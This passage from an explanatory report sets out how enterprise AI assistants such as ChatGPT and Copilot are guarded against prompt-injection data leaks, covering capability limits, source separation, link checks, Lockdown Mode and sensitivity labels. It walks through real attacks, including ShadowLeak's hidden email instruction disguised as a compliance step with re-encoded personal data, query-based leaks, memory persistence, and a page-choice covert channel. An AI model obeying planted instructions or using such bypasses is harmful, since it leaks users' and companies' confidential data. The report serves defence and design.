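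Lorenzo and colleagues tested ARBITER with ordinary questions, not planted instructions. Because ARBITER's checks rely on a language model, an attacker could try to manipulate them as well. The researchers acknowledge that the accuracy may be too low for classified documents or tightly regulated finance, and they did not measure the delay that the extra checks cause. ARBITER might still help a company find files with the wrong access settings, where a mistake would waste some of an administrator's time but not disclose anything.

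### At most two of three capabilities

Most of these designs require developers to rebuild the assistant, but a company can apply a simpler rule to an agent it already has. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns Willison's three conditions for a leak into a design rule. Until research makes it possible to detect and refuse injections reliably, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

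- it processes untrustworthy input;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change something or communicate externally.

The third property is broader than Willison's because it includes actions such as deleting a file. If a task needs all three properties, Meta requires supervision, such as a person who approves each action.

An assistant that reads the supplier's email and the budget already has the first two properties. It may show Ana the comparison, but it must not send anything without her approval or load images from other servers. Without access to the budget, the same assistant could freely search the web for the supplier's reputation.

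Meta also allows an agent to change its combination during a session if the change goes only one way. An agent could research suppliers on the web, then permanently disable external communication and open the budget. The web pages would still be in its context and could distort the answer, but the agent could no longer send the budget anywhere. If it opened the budget first, it would have the budget in its context while reading strangers' web pages and could still reach the web.

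Meta lists misinformation in the agent's answer among the risks the rule does not cover. It also cautions that people may approve a warning without reading it.

### Permissions for each task

*Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) proposes applying such a rule automatically to each request. Companies usually leave every tool an agent's role might need available for every task. Under this proposal, the agent would receive a permission only if its department may hold it, a classifier predicts that the task needs it, and company policy does not ban the resulting combination of permissions. One ban prevents an agent that can read the company database from also sending external email or making web requests.

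For Ana's comparison, the classifier should grant permission only to read her mail and the budget. A planted instruction to email the budget would fail because the agent would have no permission to send email. The classifier makes its prediction from Ana's request before the agent reads the offer, so text in the offer can't add permissions. This is close to Hardy's remedy for the confused deputy, although each permission covers a whole tool rather than a single file. Even if an attacker influenced the request itself, the agent could receive only permissions that the department may hold and the bans allow.

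Noyan has not yet trained the classifier or tested the full design. The study provides training data of 600 invented tasks for six departments of a fictional company. A language model labelled each task with the permissions it needed, out of a possible 15. Noyan checked 60 of the tasks, then reviewed and settled every disagreement. After this review, the model's labels were entirely correct for 85 per cent of the tasks. The model withheld a needed permission in 4.4 per cent of cases, which would interrupt somebody's work. It granted an unnecessary one in 0.2 per cent, which would give an attacker more to use. These figures rest on one reviewer's judgement.

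The invented tasks also revealed gaps in the company's policy. At first, in 46 cases, a plausible request needed a permission its department lacked. Noyan reduced these to three by widening some departments' permissions and clarifying the policy. One change let agents in engineering, security and data analysis read email, which made them more useful but also exposed them to text from outsiders.

Permissions are harder to set in advance for a long task. An agent investigating a fault may start with a single ticket and discover that it needs to read and run the code. The system must either stop the agent at that point or grant more permissions at the start than the request seems to need. Bans can also be too broad. A rule against web requests would block a harmless request to one of the company's own servers, unless the system can distinguish internal addresses from external ones.

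OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies, also recommends limiting an agent's authority to the task at hand and preventing untrusted text from authorising consequential actions on its own. In one example, an agent that processes invoices finds that a software subscription is about to expire and tries to renew it. The agent may be allowed to pay that vendor that amount, but nobody has asked it to enter into a new contract, so the renewal should require separate approval.

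In another example, an agent reads customers' cases and drafts replies. OpenAI notes that having a person approve each reply controls what the agent sends in those replies, but the agent has still read the sensitive records and might disclose them by another permitted route. OpenAI therefore advises companies to limit both the data an agent can read and the ways it can affect the outside world.

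## October 2025 to December 2026: products that separate web search from company data

By mid-2025, ChatGPT had a feature that met all three conditions for a leak. Deep research, which OpenAI launched in February 2025, is an agent that reads sources for five to 30 minutes and then writes a report with citations. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* (2026), companies could connect it to Outlook, SharePoint and other internal sources from 4 June 2025, and it combined what it found there with material from the web.

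Two weeks later, on 18 June, the security company Radware reported to OpenAI that a single email could make the agent send data from a user's mailbox to an outsider. Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes a test in which the mailbox held a personnel email with an employee's name and address, and an attacker's email with hidden instructions. The user asked the agent to research the day's emails about a process for new employees. The agent read both emails, then requested a page from the attacker's server and included the name and address in the request.

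EchoLeak needed the employee's app to load an image. In ShadowLeak, the request came from OpenAI's servers, so the user saw nothing unusual and the company's network monitoring had nothing to inspect.

Several defences stopped Radware's early attempts. The agent refused plain instructions to send personal data out and treated the attacker's address as suspicious. Radware studied the reasoning that ChatGPT displayed and learned to present the transfer as an authorised compliance step. The agent still would not put personal details into a web request, so Radware had the model convert them into another format first. The software carrying out the request then received only a harmless-looking string. No fixed rule limited which sites the agent could contact, although OpenAI already restricted the sites from which ChatGPT would display images.

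Radware reports that the final version worked every time in repeated tests, but does not say how many tests it ran. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) gives part of an email with the same wording as an example that worked 50 per cent of the time. Radware had several versions of the email, so both figures may be right. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August without telling Radware, and marked it as resolved on 3 September. Radware published its findings that month.

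### A search query as an outgoing channel

Johann Rehberger, whose report on image leaks had led Microsoft to change its products, showed in 2025 that a tool can leak data even if it only looks things up. When a company connected its own tool to deep research, OpenAI required the tool to offer only two functions, search and fetch, so the agent couldn't change or delete anything. But the agent writes each search query, and whoever runs the tool receives it, including any private data it contains.

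In Embrace The Red's *How Deep Research Agents Can Leak Your Data*, Rehberger connected ChatGPT to Linear, a program for tracking software tasks, and to a server that recorded every query it received. Rehberger planted instructions in task tickets and in the server's description of its own tool, then made an ordinary research request for a table of open tasks. ChatGPT sent the server confidential details from Linear, and in one query it combined the name of a live service with login details from several tickets. The agent also followed an old ticket that Rehberger had written to test another company's product, and started looking for a way to post a message in Slack.

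Rehberger gives no date for a report to OpenAI or for a fix. OpenAI may not have considered this a flaw, since its documentation already said that information from connected apps could inform ChatGPT's web searches, which went to Bing and the shopping company Shopify. Rehberger advises users to separate sources themselves by not connecting a sensitive source and an untrusted one in the same research run.

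### Company knowledge

On 23 October 2025 OpenAI launched company knowledge, a ChatGPT feature that searched a business's connected apps and cited the passages it used. It ran on a version of GPT-5 trained to work across many sources. Turning the feature on disabled web search, according to OpenAI's *Work smarter with your company knowledge in ChatGPT*. Users could turn company knowledge off and continue the same conversation with its existing context.

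The web-search limit looks like a temporary gap in a new product. OpenAI did not give security as the reason for it. The launch post covers encryption, sign-in and access controls under security, but mentions the limit only in the instructions for using company knowledge. ChatGPT also couldn't create charts or images while company knowledge was on, and OpenAI planned to integrate the feature with ChatGPT's other capabilities within months. The limit still improved security while it lasted, because a web page could not influence an answer drawn from company files, and the agent could not put those files into a web query.

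Company knowledge kept out web pages, but it could still read text written by outsiders. In OpenAI's example, it prepares an employee for a client call from Slack messages, call notes, support tickets and emails with the client, and clients write some of that text. If Ana's company had connected her mailbox, she could have used company knowledge to compare the supplier's offer with the budget, and an instruction planted in the offer would still have reached the model.

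The switch also controlled tools rather than data. Let Cₜ be the context after turn t of a conversation. Then

Cₜ = Cₜ₋₁ + questionₜ + resultsₜ + answerₜ,

where the results can come only from the tools that are available in that turn. Switching company knowledge off changes the next results but removes nothing from Cₜ₋₁. Suppose Ana asks for the highest price her company will pay, then switches the feature off and asks about the supplier's reputation. The web search may return a page that the supplier wrote, and the price limit is still in the context when the model reads it. A planted instruction could then make the model include the limit in its next search. A Chinese Wall would have kept the web closed for the rest of the conversation.

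The opposite order is safer at first. If Ana searches the web and then switches company knowledge on, a planted instruction can distort the answer but cannot send anything out through a web search. That protection ends when she switches company knowledge off to search the web again.

OpenAI explained that ChatGPT might still use connected apps, and so reach company data, when company knowledge was not selected, but with less depth and less detailed citations. Deep research also continued to combine web and company sources.

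OpenAI had a second separation rule at the time, which also depended on the order of actions. ChatGPT's memory feature keeps information about a user from one chat to the next. Once ChatGPT had used a connected app in a chat, it could not use memory in that chat. Radware's *ZombieAgent* reports that ChatGPT could still read memory first and then open a connected app. Instructions planted in a file could therefore make ChatGPT save a standing instruction to memory, which in later chats led it to read an email containing the rest of the attacker's instructions. Radware reported this and related flaws on 26 September 2025, and OpenAI fixed them on 16 December.

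### The plugin that replaced it

By September 2026 OpenAI had replaced company knowledge with a plugin of the same name. The limitations section of the December 2026 help page no longer lists web search. The plugin works in existing conversations as well as new ones, so it can bring internal data into a chat that already contains web pages. ChatGPT may also use the plugin when the user hasn't mentioned it, whereas users knew when the old feature was on.

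OpenAI doesn't state whether one answer from the plugin can also draw on a live web search, but its other documents suggest that the two can run together. OpenAI explains in a help page on connected apps that information in a conversation may inform a web search if the relevant source permits one, and that some connected sources restrict web access. The old limit seems to have become a setting that varies by source. ChatGPT Work, an agent that OpenAI introduced in July 2026, works across a company's apps and files, and its desktop version has a built-in browser for gathering information from websites.

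Microsoft made a similar change when it dropped Copilot's separate Work and Web tabs. Neither company has said that combining web search with company data reduces security.

Since August 2026, administrators have been able to allow tasks in ChatGPT Work that run whenever a new Gmail message arrives. The permission is off by default. When it is on, an attacker can start such a task by sending an email, without waiting for someone to ask the assistant a question.

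### Two calls in place of one

Developers who build their own research tools can separate web search from company data more strictly. OpenAI's *Deep research*, a guide for developers, recommends splitting work that involves sensitive data into two model calls. The first call searches the public web without access to private data, and the second can use the private data but not the web. In this case, OpenAI gives security as the reason for the separation.

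The guide illustrates the danger with an agent that assesses potential customers by reading a record from the company's customer database and then searching the web for background. An attacker's page that ranks highly in the search results contains an instruction to put the whole record into the agent's next query. The record can leak because the same model holds it and writes the query.

Let q be the question, W the public web and D the private data. With two calls, the work becomes

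(requests, notes) = f(q, W), followed by answer = g(q, notes, D).

The first function does not include D, so whoever receives the web requests sees the same thing whatever the private data contain, even if the model obeys every planted instruction it reads. A filter cannot give this guarantee. The guarantee holds only if the question contains nothing secret and the second call has no outgoing channel of its own. OpenAI warns that opening a link in the results, including a link to an image, can send data to whoever runs the site. An app that loads images in the second answer would therefore reopen a route for private data to leave.

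False content can still pass from the first call to the second in the notes. A supplier might invent a record of punctual deliveries on its page, and the second call might recommend the supplier because of it. If the notes include a planted instruction, the second call might also look up the competitors' contracts and slant its comparison. Passing on only restricted values, as FIDES does, would keep out the instruction but not the invented record.

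If the assistant reads private data first, no web page can influence which files the first call reads or what it concludes from them. The second call then uses the web with those conclusions in its context, so it can leak them. OpenAI suggests that developers who use this order add a monitor, a language model that examines each tool call and blocks any that seem to send data out. The monitor is another filter, and an attacker might get past it by reformatting the data as Radware did, although Radware did not test such a monitor. The developer could instead start the web call with an empty context and a new question that contains only what the company is willing to disclose.

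| Arrangement | Can private data enter web requests? | What can a planted web instruction affect? |
|---|---|---|
| One call with both sources | Yes | Later requests, the choice of private files and the answer |
| Web first, then private data without web access | No, if the question contains none | Later requests, the choice of private files and the answer |
| Private data first, then the web in the same context | Yes | Later requests and the final answer |
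| Private data first, then the web in an empty context | Only what the new question contains | Later requests and the web findings |

Searching the web first works for Ana if she wants to know about steel prices before she looks at the budget. It works less well in OpenAI's own example, where the agent gets the names of the companies to look up from the customer database. If the first call ran without the database, somebody would have to supply those names, which would then appear in the search queries.

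OpenAI's advice on human approval is inconsistent. Developers must turn it off when they connect a private source to a deep research model, because search and fetch only read data and OpenAI thinks approval adds less value there. Yet the same guide describes an untrusted server that returns no results, only a request to include customer data in the next search. Rehberger had demonstrated a similar leak. A person approving each query might notice the data, although few people would read dozens of queries closely. OpenAI recommends other checks, such as rules on query format and regular log reviews.

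### OpenAI's link check

If external and internal sources stay in one context, the remaining option is to control what data leaves it. OpenAI was slow to do this. In Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, Rehberger recalls that the company showed little interest when told about data leaks through images in early 2023. It added a first check in December 2023 but left it out of its Mac and iPhone apps, and Rehberger found ways around it.

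After ShadowLeak, OpenAI stopped ChatGPT from altering web addresses, so it could no longer attach data to them. In the ZombieAgent research, Radware got around this rule by giving the model many complete addresses. The model leaked data by choosing which ones to open.

In January 2026 OpenAI described a stricter check in *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link*. A separate program collects addresses from the public web without access to users' conversations. ChatGPT opens an address automatically only if that exact address is in the collection. Otherwise it tries another site or warns the user that the address may include information from the conversation. An address built from Ana's budget will almost certainly not be in the collection.

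OpenAI considered using a list of trusted sites instead, but found that many reputable sites redirect visitors elsewhere, which is how EchoLeak got past Microsoft's list. It also found that strict lists produce so many warnings that people learn to click through them. By March 2026, OpenAI was also applying its own check to searches and page visits in deep research, which covers the route ShadowLeak had used.

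The check leaves a smaller version of the ZombieAgent channel open, because a choice among publicly known addresses still carries information, like the choice among fixed answers in FIDES. Rehberger notes that a large website may already have enough indexed pages for an attacker to assign a meaning to each. A choice among 36 pages conveys about 5.2 bits, enough for a letter or a digit, and a choice among 4,096 conveys 12. A price limit below ten million takes about 23.3 bits, so two visits to a site with 4,096 pages could reveal it. The attacker still has to get the model to follow the scheme. Rehberger suggests stopping the agent from visiting the same page twice in a session, which would make long leaks harder but would barely affect a leak as short as a price. Some of OpenAI's own developers may also not know about the check and may build features without it.

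OpenAI claims only that the check prevents data from leaking unnoticed through the URL itself. A page that passes can still contain untrustworthy content, including instructions that the agent may follow.

One test suggests that ChatGPT's protections as a whole make a large difference. *The Framing Gap* (2026) placed a secret in an agent's context, told the agent to protect it and exposed the agent to planted instructions. The ChatGPT product kept the secret in all 48 valid trials, while the model that developers can use directly leaked it in up to 100 per cent of trials. If the 48 trials were independent, the product's true leak rate could still be as high as about 6 per cent. The researchers could not see inside the product, so they do not attribute the result to the link check or any other single defence. They also found that telling the model to keep the secret did little. Attacks disguised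 as part of the task succeeded 31.9 per cent of the time with that instruction and 38.1 per cent without it, a difference small enough to be chance.

### Offline search and Lockdown Mode

OpenAI's *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces* describes a setting, on by default for some regulated organisations, that limits ChatGPT's searches to pages OpenAI has already indexed or stored. Search requests stay within OpenAI's network, so they cannot reach an attacker's server. The stored pages are still external content, and OpenAI warns that they may contain malicious instructions. Offline search therefore closes an outgoing channel but leaves the other two conditions in place, whereas the original company knowledge feature also removed the web pages.

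Lockdown Mode combines offline search with other restrictions. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it on 13 February for business, education and healthcare customers. On 4 June OpenAI extended it to personal accounts and to small companies that manage their own subscriptions. It is optional, and OpenAI thinks most people don't need it. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the help page, sets out the restrictions:

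- ChatGPT can browse only stored pages.
- It may not display images in ordinary answers or retrieve them from the web.
- Deep research and agent mode are unavailable.
- Users cannot let code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editing window, use the network.
- ChatGPT cannot download files for analysis, although users can still upload them.

These restrictions are fixed, so they do not depend on the model detecting an attack. They do not affect memory or conversation sharing, and Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, keeps its network access.

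Connected apps are the largest exception. On personal and small-company accounts, Lockdown Mode blocks live access to outside services where that access conflicts with its protections. In administrator-managed workspaces, it does not turn off every app, because some companies depend on them. OpenAI advises administrators not to allow untrusted apps, or to let trusted apps write anything an attacker might see. Read-only apps carry less risk of leaking data, but they still bring in data an attacker may want.

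Ana could therefore get her comparison in Lockdown Mode if her administrator allowed the assistant to read her mailbox and the company's files. The offer could still distort the answer, but Lockdown Mode would block the usual ways of sending the budget out. For her purposes, this is a better trade-off than separating the sources.

Personal and small-company users can turn Lockdown Mode off for a single chat. As with the switch for company knowledge, the chat may already contain sensitive material when live browsing resumes, so a new chat would be safer. OpenAI says that leaks remain possible through enabled apps, "unforeseen combinations of capabilities, or newly discovered techniques", and that an instruction in an uploaded file can still cause a wrong answer.

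Administrators can also set narrower limits. OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* (2026) describes rules on what the model may enter into a tool. One rule lets the assistant send email only to the company's own domain, which would stop a planted instruction from mailing the budget to the supplier. Another separates sources within the mailbox by letting the assistant search only for messages from approved senders. This would exclude an email like Aim's, which came from a stranger, but not a dishonest offer from a supplier the company had approved. The model receives the rules in advance, so it can explain to Ana why a request fails and help her rephrase it.

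OpenAI is less clear about user approval. One part of the whitepaper says that ChatGPT requires confirmation before an app changes anything outside ChatGPT. Another part says that administrators can set it to ask only before important or sensitive actions, or allow broader use. A company that relies on confirmation should check its setting.

### Web search in Copilot

Copilot's short, anonymous queries to Bing are a much narrower channel than the one in ShadowLeak, where the agent contacted the attacker's server directly. But a query still reveals its subject, so one that names a takeover target could be sensitive even with the identifiers removed.

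DLP rules that block sensitive prompts do little about this. Copilot may compose a web query from a file the user has open, and a phrase like "clean energy policy" is unlikely to match any pattern an administrator has set.

Administrators who consider even short queries too risky can turn web search off. In Microsoft's example, an employee uses Copilot to compare an internal strategy with Fabrikam's latest announcement. Without web search, the employee would have to find the announcement and supply it as a file. The planted instruction would still reach Copilot through the file, but Copilot could not use a web search to send anything out.

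### What users can no longer ask

The guards block different requests, but most of them allow Ana's comparison because her supplier's text is in her mailbox, which these products treat as company data.

| Guard | A request that no longer works as asked | Ana's comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Company knowledge in 2025 | Compare our strategy with a rival's website in one answer | Works if she connects her mailbox |
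| Web first, then private data | Find recent news on every supplier named in our budget | Works in the second call |
| Link check | Open an unlisted page without asking me | Works |
| Offline web search | Tell me what the supplier announced this morning | Works |
| Lockdown Mode | Write a deep research report on our suppliers | Works if the administrator allows both apps |
| Email search limited to approved senders | Summarise offers from companies new to us | Works if the company has approved the supplier |
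| Copilot without web search | Has Fabrikam announced a policy like ours? | Works |

Offline search has other drawbacks for businesses. OpenAI warns that it may miss specialist sites and pages that require a login, and that it may not show when OpenAI stored a page. A lawyer who has to prove what a page said on a particular day needs another source. The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* argues that Lockdown Mode removes most of what makes ChatGPT's agent and research features useful, but that people who handle sensitive data should accept that loss.

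That is an opinion. OpenAI's announcements and help pages give no figures for how many requests fail under any of these guards, how often the link check interrupts a user, or how many people turn Lockdown Mode off partway through their work. The closest figures are the AgentDojo results for research systems such as FIDES, but those systems restrict agents differently.

A company could roughly estimate how much of its work depends on combining web and internal data by counting the answers that cited both a web page and an internal file before it introduced a guard. The count would miss cases in which an employee, finding the assistant restricted, pastes the company's budget into a different chatbot that the company does not control.

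## 2026: why sensitivity labels do not always bind the assistant

Most of the guards in ChatGPT and Copilot limit what the assistant can search or send. A company can also try to protect the file itself. If Ana's budget carries a Confidential label, her managers may assume that Copilot will leave it alone, but that depends on settings that the label's name does not reveal. Bertram (2026), in *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP*, tells administrators to check two things before they assure the legal department that Copilot cannot read a library of files: the usage rights that the label grants, and whether a DLP rule applies to Copilot. (Purview is Microsoft's product for classifying and protecting data.)

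### The mark, the encryption and the rule

The visible parts of a label are its name, which Excel shows while the budget is open, and any header or footer the company has added. Some labels have only these parts. If the budget has such a label, Copilot treats the budget like any other file Ana is allowed to open and displays the label with its answer.

A label can also encrypt the file and give each person certain usage rights. VIEW lets Ana read the budget, and EXTRACT lets her copy text from it. Microsoft requires EXTRACT before Copilot can show Ana text from an encrypted file, presumably because an answer in effect copies the text. If she has only VIEW, Copilot can give her a link to the budget but will not summarise it, and she cannot use Copilot in Excel while the budget is open.

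Encryption alone therefore doesn't block Copilot. When an administrator sets up an encrypting label, Microsoft preselects the Editor permission level, which includes EXTRACT. Whoever applies the encryption also has EXTRACT, whatever the label allows other people. If Ana encrypted the budget herself, Copilot could still summarise it for her.

A DLP rule applies based on an item's label, regardless of Ana's rights. If the rule covers Confidential items, Copilot may not use their contents, even for someone entitled to copy them. But the administrator has to select Copilot as a location for the rule, and Microsoft then disables all other locations in the same policy. A company that already has a policy against emailing Confidential files to outsiders therefore needs a separate one for Copilot. Copilot policies became generally available only in June 2025, according to Microsoft 365 for IT Pros'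 *Use Data Loss Prevention to Stop Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat from Processing* (2025). They also require one of Microsoft's more expensive licences, and Bertram warns that some companies that pay for Copilot therefore cannot use them.

The table shows how Copilot treats the budget in each case, assuming that Ana may open it.

| State of the budget | What Copilot does when Ana asks about it |
|---|---|
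| Confidential label only | Uses the contents and displays the label |
| Label with encryption; Ana has VIEW and EXTRACT | Uses the contents and displays the label |
| Label with encryption; Ana has only VIEW | Does not summarise the budget, but may link to it |
| Label, and a DLP rule for Confidential items | Does not use the contents, but may cite the budget |
| DLP rule for Confidential items, but no label on the budget | Uses the contents |

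Bertram's account mostly agrees with Microsoft's documentation, but Bertram writes that a label that encrypts without granting EXTRACT blocks summaries everywhere, whereas Microsoft lists exceptions. In the Edge browser, Copilot can use encrypted content from the open tab without EXTRACT, unless the customer uses DLP in Edge. Copilot Chat can also return content if someone encrypted it separately from its label and granted only VIEW. That exception is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's statement in the same document that Copilot honours EXTRACT however it was applied. For the most sensitive files, Microsoft offers Double Key Encryption, in which the customer holds one of two keys. Copilot cannot read such a file even while the user has it open.

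Administrators can also set a label to stop Office programs from sending a file's contents to Microsoft for analysis. This turns off Copilot for the file in those programs, but it also turns off text prediction, automatic labelling and the warnings that DLP rules show users. In October 2026, Windows Forum's *Purview Sensitivity Labels Now Block All Office Content Analysis Features* (2026) reported that the setting now covered every feature in Word, Excel and PowerPoint that sends content for analysis, including for existing labels.

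The evidence conflicts on how this setting affects Copilot Chat. Bertram quotes Microsoft as saying that the contents remain available there, and cites a test by the website Practical 365 as showing the same. In that test, however, Copilot Chat could cite the document but not summarise it. A company that wants to rely on the setting should test it first.

### Confidential emails in Copilot Chat

A correctly configured rule can also fail to run. On 21 January 2026, customers reported that Copilot Chat was summarising emails labelled confidential, although their companies had DLP rules against it. Microsoft acknowledged the fault in notice CW1226324. *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (Microsoft 365 for IT Pros, 2026) reports that Microsoft's notice of 3 February attributed the fault to a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up labelled items in the Sent Items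 and Drafts folders. The rules seemed to work correctly in other folders. By 10 February, Microsoft was rolling out a fix that it expected to complete by 24 February.

This was not a scope violation, because there was no attacker and no outsider's text influenced the answers. Microsoft said in a statement quoted by the American radio station WFMD that the users had written the affected emails themselves, and that the fault gave nobody new access.

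Encryption also offered limited protection because users had written the emails themselves. Anyone who encrypts an email keeps the EXTRACT right to it, so Copilot may summarise it for that person. Of the three mechanisms, only the DLP rule could have kept Copilot out of those emails. While the rule was failing, Copilot might have followed an instruction planted in another message and reached text that the company had meant to exclude.

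It is unclear how long the fault lasted. WFMD dates it from 21 January, but that was the day customers first reported it. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros asks whether the fault had always existed or came with a later change. It also expresses surprise that Microsoft's tests missed the fault, since confidential messages obviously end up in Sent Items.

After the repair reached its own account, Microsoft 365 for IT Pros sent a confidential message about a fictitious "Project Bunny" and asked Copilot about the project. Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the content. The rule was working again, but Copilot still confirmed that the message existed.

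### What the rules do not cover

Copilot's citations can disclose information in the same way, because a file's title can itself be sensitive. *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026) describes a comedy sketch in which Copilot helps an employee plan her goals and finds a file called "Restructuring Final V3, Don't Share". She would learn a good deal from the title alone. Companies can avoid this by hiding a whole SharePoint site from Copilot, which works best if the sensitive files are all in one place.

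Unlabelled files are a larger gap. If nobody has labelled the budget, a rule for Confidential items doesn't apply to it. Bertram warns of this, and Microsoft's list of conditions supports the warning. A rule can check for a label on a file or email, a pattern in the typed prompt, or an external sender, but not for a missing label.

Older files are especially likely to lack a sensitivity label. A company can give a document library a default label, but files already there stay unlabelled until somebody changes them. *Auto-Label Policy puts Sensitivity Labels on Files at Rest* (Redmond, 2026) describes a new policy that finds and labels these files. Each company can have only one such policy, and it can cover no more than ten sites, so a large company could not clear its backlog this way.

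Microsoft's DLP also does not yet scan files uploaded or linked in a prompt. If Ana attaches a copy of the budget, DLP checks the words she types but not the file. Bertram lists files dragged into a prompt among the places the block does not reach, which fits Microsoft's description. *Microsoft Purview Ignite 2026* (Hoitingh, 2026) reports that Microsoft has announced scanning for attachments, with most of its new features due in preview in January 2027.

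Microsoft's documentation lists several narrower gaps:

- The rule for labelled items covers only emails sent since 1 January 2025, and no calendar invitations.
- Copilot does not recognise labels on Teams chats or meetings, although it does recognise those on meeting invitations.
- A label on a Teams team or a SharePoint site does not pass to the files and messages inside it.
- Copilot Chat ignores labels on data that arrive through plugins or connectors.
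- Copilot cannot read labels that another organisation applied, so a Confidential mark from Ana's supplier has no effect.

Microsoft has closed one gap in the rule, which used to cover only files in SharePoint and OneDrive, although Copilot could also work on a file that Ana had opened from her laptop or a USB stick. Microsoft (2026) announced in *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files* that it would extend the rule to Word, Excel and PowerPoint files in any location, starting in April. It had marked the change as launched by 17 July.

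A rule may also take time to start working. Microsoft says changes can take up to four hours to reach Copilot. Redmond (2026), in *Why Some DLP Policies Need Days to Start Working*, found much longer delays for some new rules, including the one that excludes external email. Word, Excel and PowerPoint check the rule only when they open a file, so if Ana labels the budget while working on it, the rule takes effect the next time she opens it.

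Channel Agent, an assistant that answers questions in a shared Teams channel, has more serious gaps. Microsoft says that companies cannot use a DLP rule to stop it from summarising labelled files. The agent also checks the EXTRACT right only for the person who asks, although everyone in the channel can read the answer. If Ana asked about the budget in a channel with 30 members, people with no right to open the file could see its figures. Denning's rule for combined data would forbid this, because not everyone in the channel is allowed to read the budget. The agent warns Ana of the risk but leaves the decision to her.

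### A rule about who wrote the text

A sensitivity label records how secret an item is, but not who wrote it or whether it may contain instructions from an outsider. A label on the budget therefore does not mark the supplier's offer as a possible source of such instructions.

The DLP option that excludes external email comes closer to an integrity label. Microsoft compares the sender's domain with the company's own domains and does not examine the body. If the domain is external, Copilot is not allowed to use or cite the email in an answer, and the user sees a message that company policy has excluded some content. This is stricter than the rule for labelled items, which allows citations.

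Because the rule checks only the sender, it is hard to bypass with clever wording, but it can treat external text as internal once someone copies it into an internal email. If a colleague forwards the supplier's offer to Ana, the forwarded email comes from the company's domain. Her reply to the supplier may quote the offer in full, and it is also an internal message in her Sent Items. Microsoft does not describe any tracking of text between emails, so Copilot could probably still read the offer in either place.

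The option has been in preview since June 2026. Microsoft has moved its general release from January to June 2027.

### Labels on files that Copilot creates

If Copilot writes a report based on a confidential budget, the report may contain the same figures, and a DLP rule will miss them if the report has no label. Microsoft addresses this with label inheritance, in which a new file takes its label from the material used to create it.

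Copilot in Word has had a form of inheritance since 2024. Kusenberg (2026), in *Copilot Created the Document*, reports that Microsoft extended it on 1 July 2026 to files that Copilot generates itself, which previously received no label automatically. If a file draws on sources s₁ to sₙ, then

label(new file) = max(label(s₁), …, label(sₙ)),

where the maximum is the label to which the company has given the highest priority. The new file also takes on that label's protection, such as encryption.

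In a demonstration, Kusenberg had Copilot turn a conversation about a fictitious company acquisition into a Word report. The source material was labeled Highly Confidential, and Word displayed the same label when it opened the report, although Kusenberg had never opened the sensitivity menu. Copilot also wrote that the document had kept its classification. Kusenberg rightly treats the label in Word as the evidence, not Copilot's statement, because a model can write such a statement whether or not it is true.

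The rule gives a sensible result for Ana's comparison. The supplier's offer has no label that her company's Copilot can read, so a file that compares it with the Confidential budget becomes Confidential. A DLP rule can then keep the comparison out of later answers. If the budget had no label, the comparison would not inherit one, even if the figures were sensitive.

Taking the highest label resembles Denning's rule for levels such as secret and top secret, but it can fail when labels protect files for different groups. Suppose the Finance label admits Ana, Ben and the finance chief, while the Legal label admits Ana and the company's lawyer. Denning's rule would allow only

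{Ana, Ben, finance chief} ∩ {Ana, lawyer} = {Ana}

to read a document based on both. If the Legal label has the higher priority, Copilot applies that label, and the lawyer can open a document containing figures from the finance file.

Combined data can also be more sensitive than any of its sources. *Copilot for Microsoft 365*, in the newsletter copilotatwork, gives the example of one file that contains medical information under patient numbers and another that contains the personal data needed to identify the patients. Copilot gives the combined file the higher of the two files' labels, C3, although the company might want the stricter label C4 for medical records with names. The company can add an automatic labelling rule that recognises this combination, but only if somebody foresees it.

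Microsoft also lets users replace an inherited label, or remove it if their company does not require one. When Copilot cannot apply any label to a file it generates, it notifies the user, who should classify the file before sharing it. But Copilot does not add text to an existing document if the document cannot take the label.

Label inheritance also doesn't record that some of the comparison came from the supplier. Under Biba's low-water-mark policy, the file would become less trusted because it draws on an outsider's text. Copilot raises the file's secrecy label but doesn't mark it as less trusted. If Ana saves the comparison in SharePoint, it becomes an internal file, so an option that checks email senders will not exclude it. Any false claim or planted instruction that Copilot copied from the offer could then reach a later answer, perhaps one for a colleague who has never heard of the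 supplier.

### A leak before the file exists

Label inheritance could not have stopped EchoLeak, because the data left while the app was displaying the answer. Copilot reads the sources, writes an answer and displays it. Ana may then ask for a Word file, which receives its label only at that point. If an image in the answer has already sent her price limit to the supplier's server, the label protects only the company's copy.

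The label shown with the answer only informs Ana. Microsoft's *Classify and protect Copilot content with sensitivity labels* explains that labels do not apply directly to prompts or responses. To stop the leak, the app would have to check that label before contacting another server, as Denning's rule requires.

A DLP rule on the sources acts early enough, but it prevents Ana from getting her comparison. It also blocks every other question about the contents of a Confidential file, including the many that involve no text from outsiders.

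### Sensitive files without labels

Microsoft plans to make DLP less dependent on labels. Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026) reported on 3 December that a new rule would cover Copilot Cowork, an agent for longer tasks across several Office programs. The rule would keep unlabelled files and emails out of Cowork's answers if Microsoft's software had already classified them as sensitive. Microsoft expects both the preview and the general release in January 2027.

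The change builds on a DLP extension for Cowork that Microsoft (2026) listed as in development in September. That extension covers labelled sources, sensitive prompts and web searches, but it would not stop an unlabelled budget from getting through. The January rule is meant to address that case.

The software classifies items by looking for sensitive information types, such as passport or card numbers. This suits customer records better than Ana's budget, which is sensitive because its prices would be useful to a supplier. A company can define its own types, for instance from the codes in its budgets. The rule relies on earlier classification, so it would presumably miss a file that the software had not yet scanned or had classified as harmless.

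Hoitingh expects the new protection to make companies less dependent on labelling everything, but warns that Microsoft is changing its built-in information types. More precise types could still cause unexpected blocks or gaps in existing rules, so Hoitingh advises companies to retest those rules.

### Files that too many people can open

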